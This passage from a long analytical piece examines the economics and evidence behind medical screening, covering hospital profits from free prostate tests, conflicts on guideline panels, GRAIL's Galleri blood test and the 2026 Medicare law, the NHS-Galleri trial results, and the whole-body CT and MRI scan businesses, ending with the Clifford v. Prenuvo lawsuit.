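Juries that can override custom may also demand more testing. Washington state's highest court required more than the customary testing in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). The plaintiff had lost much of her sight to glaucoma, an eye disease that a simple pressure test can detect. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, because only about one in 25,000 people that age had the disease. The court held her doctors liable anyway, because the test was inexpensive and harmless. The judges had a seriously injured plaintiff in front of them, but nobody who had received a false positive result.

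A weaker custom rule will therefore discourage unhelpful tests only if courts take evidence of their harms seriously. Peters argues that juries can apply the new standard responsibly. That may be true of malpractice cases in general, but screening cases are especially hard because jurors have to weigh one person's visible illness against small harms to thousands of people who never come to court.

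It is too early to know whether the restatement has changed how doctors test. The ALI Adviser's *Torts* notes that the US Supreme Court cited it in *Chiles v. Salazar*. That case was about Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, so the citation does not make the new standard law in malpractice suits. Each state's courts or legislature must decide whether to adopt it. Aaron and colleagues expect many courts to keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now, and in those states a doctor is still safest doing what most other doctors do.

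## How hospitals, specialists and test makers profit from screening

Hospitals, test makers and specialists earn money from screening whether or not it helps people live longer. A hospital can give away a screening test and still make money, because it charges for the scans, biopsies and operations that follow abnormal results. A test maker usually earns nothing from that later work, so it has to sell as many tests as it can, which is much easier once insurers pay for them. Specialists earn money by treating what screening finds, and some help write the guidelines on who should be screened.

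### A hospital's forecast for free prostate tests

In the late 1990s Otis Brawley, then still at NCI, visited a cancer centre and found himself sitting next to one of its marketing staff. The centre offered free prostate tests at a shopping mall, and the marketer had several years of data on what happened next. Brawley (2012), in *Fighting Patient Mistreatment in America*, recalls his forecast for 1,000 men over 50:

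| | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Men with an abnormal result | 145 |
| Of these, men who go to a competitor | 10 |
| Men who come to the hospital for follow-up | 135 |
| Average charge for follow-up | $3,000 |
| Total charges for follow-up (135 × $3,000) | $405,000 |
| Cancers found among the 135 | 45 |

The marketer also knew what share of the 45 would have surgery or radiation, and how many would become so incontinent that the hospital could sell them an artificial sphincter. He apologised that Viagra had made his estimate for penile implants less reliable. He had also estimated how many extra mammograms and chest-pain visits the goodwill would bring in. When Brawley asked how many lives the tests would save, the marketer replied that no study had shown that they saved any.

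The follow-up charges alone come to $405 for every man tested, many times the cost of a PSA test. Two-thirds of that comes from the 90 men in whom doctors found no cancer. A hospital earning this money would lose income if it switched to a more accurate test. In the earlier example of a disease affecting 1% of people, raising the test's specificity from 90% to 95% made a useless test useful by halving the false positives, from 99 to 49.5 per 1,000 people tested. If the hospital charged $3,000 to follow up each false positive, it would lose almost $150,000 for every 1,000 people tested.

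The bills grow once doctors find a cancer. Brawley describes a patient named Ralph, whose wife had sent him to a free screening at a mall. One of 12 samples from his prostate contained low-grade cancer. A young surgeon, whose hospital was advertising him, removed the prostate with a new robot. When Ralph's blood still contained PSA, another doctor gave him radiation and billed his insurer $80,000, as much as the charges for following up 27 abnormal results. The radiation injured Ralph so badly that he needed one bag for stool and another for urine, though few men suffer as much as he did.

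Brawley recalled the conversation about 15 years later and did not name the hospital, so nobody can check the forecast. At least one detail is wrong. He places the visit two weeks after President Clinton's May 1997 apology for the Tuskegee syphilis study, but Viagra did not go on sale until 1998. *How We Do Harm by Otis Webb Brawley, M.D* (johnshaplin, 2012), a blog post, reproduces the version in Brawley's book, which gives 40 to 45 cancers and says the ten lost patients had insurance that the hospital did not accept. These differences hardly matter to the argument, because any hospital that keeps billing records could make such a forecast without knowing whether anyone lived longer.

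Hospitals still offer free prostate tests. *To boost prostate-cancer prevention, doctors get into the game* (Berg, 2025) describes a Seattle health system that ran them at ice hockey matches. Such events may reach men who seldom see a doctor, and the staff may want to help them. A large trial has since found that PSA screening reduces deaths from prostate cancer, so some of the men tested may benefit. But if the organisers earn money from follow-up, they have little reason to stop when new evidence weakens the case for the test.

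Income can also lead a hospital to offer a proven test to the wrong people. By 2012 a trial had shown that lung scans save lives among heavy smokers. Brawley says that screening 27,000 people saved 84 lives, while follow-up procedures killed 16 people. Yet he says a hospital in Atlanta was advertising scans to non-smoking women in their forties who had lived in a city for more than ten years, and that its business plan relied on a quarter of non-smokers getting a false positive. These women were far less likely to have lung cancer, but the follow-up procedures were no safer for them.

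Hospitals have different incentives when they pay for the follow-up themselves. Kaiser Permanente, the health system that mails bowel cancer tests to its members, also insures them, so a needless colonoscopy costs it money. Its managers therefore have a reason to promote a test only if they expect it to be worth the follow-up.

### Artery scans sold from buses

Companies such as Life Line Screening and HealthFair have sold packages of artery scans directly to the public, from buses and in church halls, often in partnership with a local hospital. The company charges the customer, and the hospital gets to advertise to people who may soon need a specialist. In 2014 Public Citizen, a consumer group, urged 20 hospitals and other medical institutions to end their partnerships with HealthFair.

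A typical package combines tests for which the evidence differs widely. The Task Force gives a B grade to a single ultrasound scan of the abdomen for men aged 65 to 75 who have ever smoked, because the scan can find a bulge in the main artery before it bursts. It gives an I to a test for narrowed arteries in the legs, and a D to scanning the arteries in the neck for narrowing that could cause a stroke. A customer who buys all three together may not realise that the Task Force advises against the neck scan.

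The neck scan has a D grade partly because serious narrowing of the artery is rare. Suppose 1% of customers have it, and the scan detects 90% of those cases but also gives a positive result to 8% of people without it. Of 1,000 people scanned, nine would get a correct positive result and 79 would get a false one. Doctors may then order further scans or operate on the artery, and the operation can itself cause a stroke.

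### Specialists on guideline panels

Hospitals and companies can sell more tests if a respected guideline recommends them. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines for screening mammography* (Norris and colleagues, 2012) examined whether a guideline's advice on mammograms for women in their forties depended on who wrote it. The study covered 12 guidelines with 178 authors in total.

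| | Recommended routine mammograms | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Panel included a radiologist | 5 | 0 |
| Panel had no radiologist | 3 | 4 |

Family doctors and other primary care physicians made up 38% of the people who wrote guidelines recommending routine mammograms, and 90% of those who wrote guidelines that did not recommend them. Lead authors who had recently published more on diagnosing and treating breast disease were also more likely to favour screening.

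With only 12 guidelines, the pattern could be due to luck. If five of the 12 panels had been chosen at random to include a radiologist, there would have been about a 7% chance that all five were among the eight that favoured screening. Even if the pattern is real, it does not prove that radiologists distorted the evidence to protect their income. Organisations choose their own authors, and one that already favours screening may invite radiologists because it values their work. Radiologists may also favour mammograms because they know the technology well, or because they have seen many women whose cancers were found too late. Family doctors have biases too, since they earn little from mammograms but have to find time to discuss them.

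Researchers would have to assign specialists to panels at random and give every panel the same evidence to separate these explanations, and nobody does this with real guidelines. The evidence on direct payments from industry is also uncertain. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations* (Nejstgaard et al., 2020) pooled four studies covering 86 guidelines, mostly on treatments. Guidelines whose authors had financial ties were 26% more likely to recommend the product, but the uncertainty ranged from 7% less likely to 69% more likely.

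A public body can still have good reason to exclude people with a financial stake, because neither it nor outside readers can tell which members' judgement the money has affected. The Task Force's present members all serve under conflict-of-interest waivers, and they could soon make decisions worth a lot of money to the makers of a new kind of cancer test.

### What Galleri detects

Galleri, a blood test made by the Californian company GRAIL, checks a single sample for signs of more than 50 cancers. Tumours release fragments of DNA into the blood, and the pattern of chemical tags on these fragments, called methylation, differs from that of healthy cells. Software trained on samples from people with and without cancer searches for the tumour patterns. If it finds one, the report names the organ where the cancer probably began, and doctors look for it with scans or biopsies.

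Americans can already buy the Galleri test with a prescription, typically for $700 or more, according to ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved it but allows laboratories to sell certain tests without approval.

Galleri is attractive because most cancer deaths come from cancers that have no routine screening test, such as pancreatic cancer, and because it gives few false positives. Its main weakness is that it misses most cancers, especially small ones, which release less DNA. In the British trial it detected about 60% of stage IV cancers, which have spread to distant organs, but only 14% of stage I cancers, according to The Daily Upside's *Grail Jumps as Cancer Test Nears Market*.

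Three studies have measured the test's accuracy. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) summarises one published in 2023, in which a quarter of the participants had previously had cancer. HealthDay's *U.S. Study Shows Blood-Based Multicancer Early Detection Test Can ID Cancer Signals* (2026) gives the final results of PATHFINDER 2, a larger North American study funded by GRAIL. Gibbs's *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial* (2026) reports on NHS-Galleri, a trial in England's National Health Service.

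| | 2023 study | PATHFINDER 2 | NHS-Galleri |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the test detected | 29% | 39% | about a third |
| Positive results that proved correct | 38% | 60% | about half |
| False positives among people without cancer | 0.9% | 0.4% | under 0.5% |

A negative result is therefore less reassuring than people might think. In PATHFINDER 2, about 1.4% of all participants were diagnosed with cancer within roughly a year, compared with about 0.8% of those who tested negative. Skipping a mammogram or colonoscopy because of a negative result would be a mistake, and GRAIL advises people to use Galleri alongside the usual tests.

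When Congress voted in early 2026 to let Medicare pay for blood tests that screen for many cancers, it had evidence that one of them, Galleri, could find cancers but none that it helped people live longer. Only a trial with a control group could show whether Galleri reduced the number of cancers found late. Galleri's maker, GRAIL, applied for FDA approval on 29 January, using results from PATHFINDER 2 and the first year of NHS-Galleri, a British trial. The company's announcement gave the British trial's primary objective as showing a reduction in late-stage cancers (GRAIL, 2026). The law passed five days later, and the result on that objective came out about two weeks after that.

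### The Medicare law of February 2026

Medicare can generally pay for a new screening test only if Congress authorises it or the Task Force gives it an A or B grade. The bill's sponsors did not want to wait for a grade. They included Representatives Jodey Arrington, a Texas Republican, and Terri Sewell, an Alabama Democrat, and Senators Mike Crapo, an Idaho Republican, and Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat. Arrington named the bill after Sewell's mother, Nancy Gardner Sewell, who died of pancreatic cancer in 2021.

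The bill had 339 co-sponsors in the House and 68 in the Senate, more than any other bill in that Congress, according to the Office of Rep. Terri Sewell's *On World Cancer Day, Rep. Sewell Celebrates Signing* (2026). Congress included it in a large spending package that President Trump signed on 3 February 2026. Few members would have wanted to explain a vote against a blood test for pancreatic cancer to a colleague whose mother had died of the disease. As in 2009, they could support screening without having to defend an interpretation of the evidence.

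The Prevent Cancer Foundation, a charity, says in *Multi-Cancer Early Detection* that it campaigned for the bill for five years and gathered support from more than 550 groups. GRAIL lobbied Congress for the bill and has sponsored some of the groups that backed it. GRAIL's money can't explain all of this support, since many patients and relatives had their own reasons to want such a test.

Legisletter's *S. 339* (2026) summarises the rules in the Senate bill:

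- Medicare can start paying on 1 January 2028, if the FDA has approved or cleared the test and the Health Secretary finds it appropriate for Medicare patients.
- It pays for no more than one test every 11 months.
- In 2028 it does not pay for anyone who was already 68 on 1 January. The limit rises to 69 in 2029, 70 in 2030, and so on.
- If the Task Force gives the test an A or B, both the age limit and the 11-month rule disappear.
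- Until 2031 Medicare pays the same rate as for a stool DNA test for bowel cancer, which has been about $509.

The age limit rises by one year every year, so it always excludes the same people, those born on or before 1 January 1960. Anyone younger can keep having the test as they grow old. This keeps the cost down at first, but the number of people covered grows each year.

Under the rules, a Task Force grade of A or B would be extremely valuable to GRAIL because it would open the test to everyone on Medicare and oblige private insurers to provide it free. The Health Secretary has power over both the Task Force and the officials who decide what Medicare covers. Under its usual standards, the Task Force would want evidence that the test helps people live longer or better before giving it a B.

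GRAIL is not making a profit yet. According to GRAIL (2026), it sold more than 56,000 tests in the third quarter of 2026 for $37.3 million, or about $666 each. It lost $103.6 million that quarter and had $789 million left, enough for about two years at that rate, so coverage from 2028 could decide its future. The Daily Upside reports that analysts at Wolfe Research valued its shares at about $150 with coverage and perhaps a third of that without it.

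Estimates of the whole market vary so much that they are little more than guesses. One research firm expects $4.6 billion by 2033, while a fund manager thought widespread insurance coverage could create a $60 billion US market by 2030. But a company can make money as soon as its test is approved. Freenome, another company that makes cancer blood tests, received $100 million from its commercial partner when the FDA approved its bowel cancer test in July (Freenome, 2026).

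### What NHS-Galleri found

GRAIL paid for the NHS-Galleri trial and an independent academic group ran it. Researchers recruited 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 and took their blood three times, a year apart. They tested the blood of 71,122 people chosen at random and stored the other 71,128 people's samples without analysing them, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Prelievo e test multicancro, la verifica invita alla prudenza*. More than 88% of participants came back for the third sample. Both groups could still have the NHS's usual screening tests.

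The researchers mainly wanted to know whether testing would reduce diagnoses at stages III and IV, when a cancer has usually spread beyond where it began. They counted these diagnoses in 12 types of cancer that together cause about two-thirds of cancer deaths, and hoped for a 20% reduction.

On 20 February 2026, Patient Care's *NHS-Galleri Data Show Fewer Stage IV Cancers, but Primary Endpoint Missed* reported GRAIL's announcement that the NHS-Galleri trial had missed its target. The researchers presented the full results to a meeting of cancer specialists on 30 May, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* published them in September. The tested group had 706 late-stage cancers and the control group had 688, according to Politis' *Καρκίνος*. The rate ratio was 1.03 (95% interval 0.92 to 1.14), meaning that late-stage cancers were 3% more common in the tested group.

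A difference of 3% could easily be due to chance, but the lower end of the interval corresponds to an 8% reduction, so the hoped-for 20% reduction almost certainly did not happen during the trial. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, a modelling study done before the results came out, had predicted a reduction of between 6% and 23%, and only the bottom of that range fits what the trial found.

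The stage IV results were better. The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026) reports 14% fewer stage IV diagnoses among the 12 cancers. Since the combined total for stages III and IV was slightly higher in the tested group, the rise in stage III cancers must have been slightly larger than the fall at stage IV. Some patients probably learned of their cancer at stage III instead of stage IV, which could help them, because doctors can cure some cancers at stage III that they can't cure later. But Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, says the fall at stage IV was not statistically significant, so it may also be due to chance.

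GRAIL emphasises the larger falls in stage IV diagnoses that it reports for later rounds, 22% in the second and 26% in the third (CLP, 2026). The company argues that the first round is a poor guide because it finds advanced cancers that were already there when the trial began. That is a fair point, but leaving out the first round makes the test look better than it is. Suppose a man joins the trial with a cancer that has already spread and would cause symptoms 15 months later. If Galleri finds it at once, the tested group has one more stage IV cancer in the first year and one fewer in the second, even if the man gains nothing. The 14% figure avoids this problem because it covers the whole period. It could still understate the benefit of longer use, since the last round brings forward some diagnoses that the control group has yet to receive.

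The ASCO Post also gives the number of cancers of all types, from which the middle row of this table follows by subtraction:

| How doctors found the cancer | Tested group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Through screening | 1,173 | 290 |
| In any other way | 2,464 | 3,110 |
| Total | 3,637 | 3,400 |

The tested group had 883 more cancers found through screening than the control group and 646 fewer found in other ways, a net difference of 237. These extra cancers either will appear in the control group later or were overdiagnosed and would never have come to light without testing. If the control group catches up over the next few years, the extra cancers were early diagnoses, but if the gap persists, many were probably overdiagnosed.

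Cancer diagnoses during emergency hospital visits also fell by about 20%. That may be good for patients, since those whose cancer is first found in an emergency tend to do badly, but earlier diagnosis does not always help people live longer.

The presentation of the results also drew criticism. The NHS-Galleri trial's announcement put the fall in the most advanced cancers ahead of the lack of an overall reduction. Richard Houlston, of the Institute of Cancer Research in London, said the researchers had presented their findings "far more positively than the overall results justify", according to Ground News' *NHS trial of blood test offers 'genuine hope'* (2026). Levin-Scherz quotes the editorial published with the journal paper, in which the answer to whether the test was ready for population-wide screening was "an unambiguous 'no.'"

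Even a definite fall in stage IV cancers would not show that fewer people die. In a British trial of ovarian cancer screening with about 200,000 women, one method reduced stage IV diagnoses by roughly a quarter. Menon and colleagues (2021) found in *Ovarian cancer population screening and mortality after long-term follow-up* that this method had not reduced deaths. Presumably doctors still couldn't cure many of the women whose cancers they found earlier.

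In The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, one researcher says it is difficult to use late-stage diagnoses to predict deaths when a test looks for many cancers at once, because the relationship between the two is unknown for most cancers. GRAIL replied that the pooled analysis concerned tests for single cancers. That is true, but it means nobody knows how well late-stage diagnoses predict deaths for Galleri, and GRAIL's trial relied on that measure.

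The trial did show that the test causes little direct harm. Fewer than 1% of participants had an adverse event related to the study, and none was serious. In PATHFINDER 2, only 0.6% of participants had an invasive procedure after a positive result, and most of these were not surgery. But testing can also harm people who never took the test. epocrates (2026) describes research in the medical journal *JAMA* that linked the extra scans and appointments from NHS-Galleri to modest delays in diagnosing other cancer patients.

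### The FDA panel's vote

On 23 September an FDA advisory panel considered GRAIL's application. All ten voting members agreed that the test was safe, but they voted only 6 to 4 that it was effective. They then voted 7 to 2, with one abstention, that its benefits outweighed its risks, according to GRAIL (2026). At least one member therefore thought the test worthwhile without being persuaded that it was effective. That is defensible if the risks are very small, but it is a low standard for a test that millions of healthy people might take every year.

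The application contained only the first year of data from NHS-Galleri, so the FDA staff's review did not mention the missed target, ABC News reports. The FDA regards the current version of Galleri as a different product from the one used in both large studies, so GRAIL tested stored blood from those studies with the new version.

NDTV's *New Blood Test Claims To Detect Over 50 Cancers Before Symptoms* (2026), an article by the chair of the American Cancer Society's screening guideline group, reports that panel members wanted the word "early" removed from the label because they were not convinced that Galleri finds cancers at their most curable stages. The FDA does not have to follow their advice. On 4 November GRAIL said it expected a decision by early in the first quarter of 2027.

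### The case for the law and the company

The 2026 law allows Medicare to pay for the test but does not state that it works, whereas Vitter's clause on mammograms set aside an expert panel's finding and made insurers pay. Sewell's office says that a test must have FDA approval and show clinical benefit, and that Medicare keeps its usual evidence-based coverage process. If officials apply that process strictly, they can decline to pay in 2028 because of the NHS-Galleri results. Her office also says that without the law, Medicare patients could have waited more than a decade after FDA approval for coverage, even for a test that saved lives.

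The weakness of this defence is that officials will face pressure to cover the test. A Medicare administrator who refuses will have to explain the decision to Congress, where more than three-quarters of House members sponsored the bill. Officials will also hear from patients who believe, rightly or wrongly, that Galleri saved them, since GRAIL sold more than 174,000 tests in the first nine months of 2026.

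GRAIL also deserves credit for paying for a large randomised trial. Governments seldom spend so much on testing a private company's product, and many screening tests spread for decades without such a trial. The academics who ran GRAIL's trial published a result that disappointed their sponsor, and critics can now use it against the test. A company that wanted only to sell tests could have avoided that risk. GRAIL's influence is easier to see in the choice of late-stage diagnoses as the main outcome. These can be compared within a few years, while comparing deaths takes much longer and might have led to a different conclusion.

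If Galleri does save lives, waiting for that answer means some people will die of cancers it would have found. If it doesn't, paying for it now wastes money and exposes healthy people to needless treatment. PATHFINDER 2 tested 185 people for each cancer it found. At $509 a test, that comes to about $94,000 per cancer, before any scans or treatment, and nobody can yet say how many of those patients will live longer.

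Medicare could reduce both risks by covering the test only for people who join a study that follows their health, as it has done with some other new technologies. GRAIL is already running Reach, a study of about 50,000 American patients, and the NHS-Galleri researchers are still following their participants to see how many die of cancer.

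## Whole-body scans sold to healthy people

GRAIL needs insurers to pay for its blood test, so it had to run a large trial and take its case to regulators and Congress. Companies that sell whole-body scans charge customers directly, so no insurer asks them for evidence and they don't need a good grade from the Task Force. Customers can often book a scan without consulting their regular doctor, who might have advised against it.

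The law doesn't require companies to prove that the scans work, either. In MedCity News' *Researchers Say Whole-Body MRI Companies Are Inflating the Scans’ Medical Benefits* (2026), Matthew Davenport, a radiologist at the University of Michigan, compares the scans with weight-loss drugs, which celebrities also advertise but whose makers had to show in trials that they worked. The main check on the scan business is therefore whether customers will pay, and this check is incomplete because they pay only for the scan. If it shows something doubtful, an insurer or a public health service usually pays to find out what it is.

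### The CT boom

CT scanners use X-rays to build detailed pictures of the inside of the body. Around 2000, clinics began selling CT scans of the whole trunk to people without symptoms. By 2001 customers were paying up to $1,500 each, according to AuntMinnie's *For the person who has everything, whole-body CT makes inroads* (2001). Researchers at Yale found that the number of centres offering body scans without a referral nearly doubled between 2001 and 2003 (AuntMinnie's *Study shows whole-body CT screening centers on the rise*). Hospitals, including one affiliated with Harvard, also began selling the scans. According to Science News' *To Your Health?*, the business looked attractive partly because scanning centres collected their full price in advance, while the radiology department at Emory University collected only about 40% of what it billed insurers.

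Advertisers made big promises, such as "These 15 minutes could save your life" (Los Angeles Times, 2003). KevinMD's *Ads for body-imaging health screens may mislead* (2004) summarises Judy Illes and colleagues' study of the advertisements and brochures. A quarter of the newspaper advertisements said that the FDA had approved the technology, although the agency had never approved it for screening. Almost none mentioned the risks or advised people to see their doctor first.

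The FDA tried to correct this impression in March 2003 with a brochure, *Full-Body CT Scans*, which warned that a scan would not necessarily bring the "peace of mind" people hoped for. The FDA said it knew of no scientific evidence that scanning people without symptoms did more good than harm. It barred the makers of CT scanners from promoting them for this use, but it does not regulate doctors, so they could go on offering the scans. A CT scan of the chest alone exposes a person to about 100 times as much radiation as an ordinary chest X-ray, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). In Britain, a government advisory committee urged companies in 2007 to stop scanning people without symptoms, and ministers announced in 2010 that they would tighten the rules (Testing Treatments' *Is anyone normal?*).

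By then the American business had already shrunk. Prices fell by half within a year, and CT Screening International closed after scanning 25,000 people at 13 centres. The Health Care Blog's *Body-Scanning Clinics didn’t make it* (2005) argued that the business shrank because clinics were running out of new customers, few old ones came back, and Americans disliked paying for care that they thought their insurer should cover. Most adults in the survey described earlier preferred a free scan to $1,000 in cash, but far fewer were willing to pay $1,000 for one.

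Price probably wasn't the only thing that put customers off, since doctors and the FDA had also issued warnings. But no American regulator closed these clinics. They failed because they had to persuade each customer to pay, which a hospital doesn't have to do when insurance covers the test.

### The companies selling MRI scans

MRI makes images with magnetic fields instead of X-rays, so the objection about radiation doesn't apply to the MRI scans companies sell today. Prenuvo, the market leader, charges $2,499 for a whole-body scan. MedCity News reports that prices start at about $1,299 at SimonMed and range from $899 for a partial scan to $3,999 for the fullest version at Ezra, which is owned by the health-testing company Function Health. Neko Health, a Swedish company, competes for the same customers.

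Prenuvo alone announced its 100,000th scan in December 2024 (Imaging Technology News, 2024), so the figure that critics and reporters often give for all these companies together, more than 100,000 people, must be out of date. Prenuvo also sells memberships, which cost from $1,199 to nearly $5,000 a year (AuntMinnie's *Prenuvo prices new whole-body MRI scan memberships*). Memberships solve the problem that the CT clinics had with repeat business. A yearly interval suits the company financially, but nobody knows how often a healthy person should have such a scan, if at all.

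Kim Kardashian, Gwyneth Paltrow and Paris Hilton have all promoted Prenuvo. The model Cindy Crawford has invested in it and posted a picture of herself and her husband beside one of its scanners. For *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis*, Nickel, Moynihan and colleagues (2025) collected 982 Instagram and TikTok posts about five tests marketed to healthy people. They took each platform's highest-ranked posts from accounts with more than 1,000 followers. The full-body MRI posts came from accounts with about 101 million followers in total.

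| Content of the post | Full-body MRI (195 posts) | All five tests (982 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned benefits | 80.5% | 87.1% |
| Mentioned harms | 20.0% | 14.7% |
| Mentioned overdiagnosis or overuse | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| Cited scientific evidence | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Told a personal story | 51.3% | 33.9% |
| Account holder had a clear financial interest | 50.3% | 68.0% |

Across all five tests, the odds that a post mentioned harms were about 76% lower if the account holder had a financial interest. The researchers counted only visible interests, such as a discount code or a free test, so the true share of account holders with an interest is probably higher. For whole-body MRI, four posts described benefits for every one that mentioned a harm. The researchers did not measure whether anyone bought a scan after seeing a post.

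Some academic hospitals now sell the scans too. Preethi Guniganti, a radiologist at Weill Cornell in New York, says in RSNA's *Whole-Body MRI Expands, Leaving Patients Weighing Risks* that patients are having them anyway, so her department may as well do them properly. Her hospital has specialists on hand and can check a new finding against a patient's earlier scans. That should prevent some needless follow-up, though perhaps not much. *How to implement a radiologist led whole-body MRI screening program*, by her colleagues Kierans, Hentel and others (2026), cites a study of more than 1,000 reports on abdominal scans, in which checking earlier images would have avoided 4.1% of the recommendations for more imaging or treatment. Her colleagues expect such checks to help more in whole-body screening, but nobody has measured this.

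### What the scans find

Kierans and colleagues report that whole-body MRI produces at least one finding in 78% to 97% of people, and that 10% to 25% of the findings are clinically significant or need further evaluation. Doctors confirm cancer in only 1% or 2% of people. The table gives results from two reviews, *Whole-body magnetic resonance imaging (WB-MRI) for cancer screening in asymptomatic subjects* (Zugni, Padhani and colleagues, 2020) and a 2025 review by Martins da Fonseca and colleagues. It also gives results from two individual groups, the screening programme described in *Applying ONCO-RADS to whole-body MRI cancer screening in a retrospective cohort* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) and Polaris, a study of Prenuvo's own customers.

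| | Scans or people | Had a biopsy | Confirmed cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zugni and colleagues (12 studies) | over 6,000 | – | 1.1% |
| Martins da Fonseca and colleagues (10 studies) | 9,024 | 2–22% | 1.57% |
| Hu and colleagues | 2,064 | – | 1.2% |
| Polaris | 1,011 | about 4% | 2.2% |

Prenuvo's doctors think these are good results. Chodakiewitz, Durand and Exuzides (2025), in *Clarifying interpretation of cancer detection utility from whole-body MRI*, note that mammograms find cancer in only 0.4% to 0.5% of women screened. They add that 64% of the cancers in their group were still localised and 68% were in organs with no routine screening. In the 12 to 16 months after the scan, only two people reported a cancer it had missed, both in the breast.

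The comparison with mammography doesn't show that the scans help anyone. A mammogram looks for one kind of cancer, often in women screened a year or two earlier, while a first whole-body scan looks for many kinds and can pick up cancers that have built up over years. More importantly, finding many cancers can be a sign of overdiagnosis. In the early 2000s, doctors in South Korea began screening healthy people for thyroid cancer with ultrasound. Diagnoses rose about 15-fold, but deaths from thyroid cancer did not fall. Surgeons removed thousands of thyroid glands, leaving some patients with nerve damage or a lifelong hormone deficiency.

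Researchers need a comparison group of similar people who had no scan to tell which discoveries helped patients. Without the scan, a Prenuvo customer's localised kidney cancer might have killed him, caused symptoms while surgeons could still cure it, or never troubled him. If the NHS-Galleri researchers had tested everyone, they could have announced hundreds of discoveries without learning that late-stage cancers had not become less common.

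The best evidence on what happens after a scan comes from a large health study in north-eastern Germany. Its researchers gave 3,371 volunteers a whole-body MRI and told 1,022 (30%) about a finding that needed attention. *The effects of incidental findings from whole-body MRI* (Richter, Sierocinski et al., 2020) compares the number of biopsies in the two years before and after the scan. After adjustment for age, medical history and other factors, people told of a finding had biopsies at about twice the rate of others. Among those told, biopsies that found no tumour rose from 97 to 169, and those that found cancer rose from 18 to 40. So the scans led doctors to some cancers, with roughly three extra negative biopsies for each extra positive one. The figures don't show whether finding those cancers helped the patients.

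Prenuvo has since published results from a much larger group. *Real-World Evidence from 80,000+ Whole-Body MRIs* (Datta, Chodakiewitz and colleagues, 2026) covers 81,786 people whom the company scanned between January 2024 and June 2025. The scans showed signs of possible cancer in 2.2% of them, but the paper doesn't report how many turned out to have it. The company's researchers emphasise that only about 5% needed further diagnostic tests. They also report that 61% had a finding of at least some possible relevance, which for most of these people meant talking to their family doctor. Under this grading system, more than half of Prenuvo's customers have a reason to see a doctor after the scan, and Prenuvo does not pay these doctors.

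### The dispute among radiologists

The American College of Radiology (2023) says there is too little evidence to recommend whole-body screening for people with no symptoms, risk factors or relevant family history. It worries that the scans will turn up vague findings that lead to needless tests and expense without improving anyone's health. The radiologists' college for Australia and New Zealand does not recommend the scans either, and a Dutch radiologist quoted by RSNA says the law in the Netherlands does not allow them for healthy people. These objections carry some weight because they go against the profession's financial interests. American radiologists had income at stake when they defended mammograms in 2009, and they would also earn more from whole-body scans.

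On 6 May 2026 Davenport and Scott Reeder, who chairs the radiology department at the University of Wisconsin, wrote in *JAMA* that the scans are "unproven, and the harms likely outweigh the benefits", according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists speak out against whole-body MRI screening in prominent editorial*. They estimated that a scan has a three in ten chance of producing an uncertain finding. Their main evidence of harm came from other kinds of screening. In one trial of ovarian cancer screening, doctors diagnosed the disease in 212 screened women and operated unnecessarily on more than 1,000, and the screening did not reduce deaths (Page, in *Doctors urge caution regarding elective MRI scans*).

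Prenuvo's doctors objected to this reasoning. In *Evaluating Whole-Body MRI Screening on Its Own Merits*, Patel, Brook and Durand (2026) argue that the failure of ovarian and thyroid screening doesn't mean whole-body MRI will fail too, and that evidence of harm from the scans themselves is limited. They also say the critics count only cancers, whereas customers want to know about fatty livers, aneurysms and fibroids too.

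They are right that the evidence of harm is incomplete and doesn't justify the word "likely". But a company that offers a test to healthy people should have to show that it helps them. The argument about other diseases needs the same kind of proof as the argument about cancer. Fatty liver made up 92% of the noteworthy liver findings in Prenuvo's large group. Doctors usually tell these patients to lose weight and drink less, which is good advice for many people who have never had a scan. The scan has decision value only if seeing the picture makes patients more likely to follow the advice. Aneurysms are a better example, because doctors can sometimes repair them before they burst. But for the most common dangerous kind, the Task Force already recommends a single ultrasound for older men who have smoked.

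### Why nobody has run the trial

Davenport thinks the companies have good reason not to find out whether their product works, because a failed trial would ruin the business and a successful one would force insurers to cover the scans, making prices collapse. The second half of this argument seems too strong, since GRAIL paid for a huge trial because it wanted insurers to cover its test. But GRAIL owns its test, while any hospital with an MRI scanner can copy what Prenuvo does, so a company that paid for an expensive trial proving that whole-body MRI saves lives would also help its competitors.

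A trial would also be expensive. Otis Brawley, whose account of the free prostate tests appears earlier, estimates that it would need 50,000 to 150,000 people and take 10 to 30 years. Ateev Mehrotra, a researcher at Brown University, told MedCity News that the government should pay for one, because funding it makes no business sense for the companies.

Prenuvo has started a study called Hercules that is about the right size. The company aims to enrol up to 100,000 adults over ten years and says it will subsidise scans for people from medically underserved groups (Radiology Business' *Cindy Crawford-backed startup Prenuvo launches clinical trial*). The study's stated purpose is to learn how whole-body MRI can improve early detection, long-term health and access to care, according to Healthcare Dive (2025). It began in May 2024 and should finish in January 2034. But WhichTrial's *An Observational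 Study On The Accuracy Of Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes it as a single-arm study, meaning everyone in it has a scan.

By 2034 Hercules could show how often the scans find cancer, how often they miss it, and how many people have unnecessary biopsies, but it can't show whether the scans help people live longer. Comparing the participants with the general population wouldn't show this either, because people who seek out a preventive scan tend to be richer and more careful about their health, and would probably live longer anyway. If Prenuvo instead offered the subsidised scans by lottery and followed the people who lost, it would have a control group.

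Whole-body MRI does not yet meet the definition of ritual testing, because its decision value is unknown and may be positive for some people. The companies selling the scans are risking their customers' money and health without knowing whether the scans help. They have also designed their largest study in a way that can't show whether customers benefit.

### *Clifford v. Prenuvo*

Sean Clifford, a New Yorker in his thirties, had a $2,500 Prenuvo scan in Manhattan on 15 July 2023. The report indicated no major problems. On 7 March 2024, he had a severe stroke that paralysed his left hand and leg. That September, he and his wife sued Prenuvo and William Weiner, the radiologist who had read the scan.

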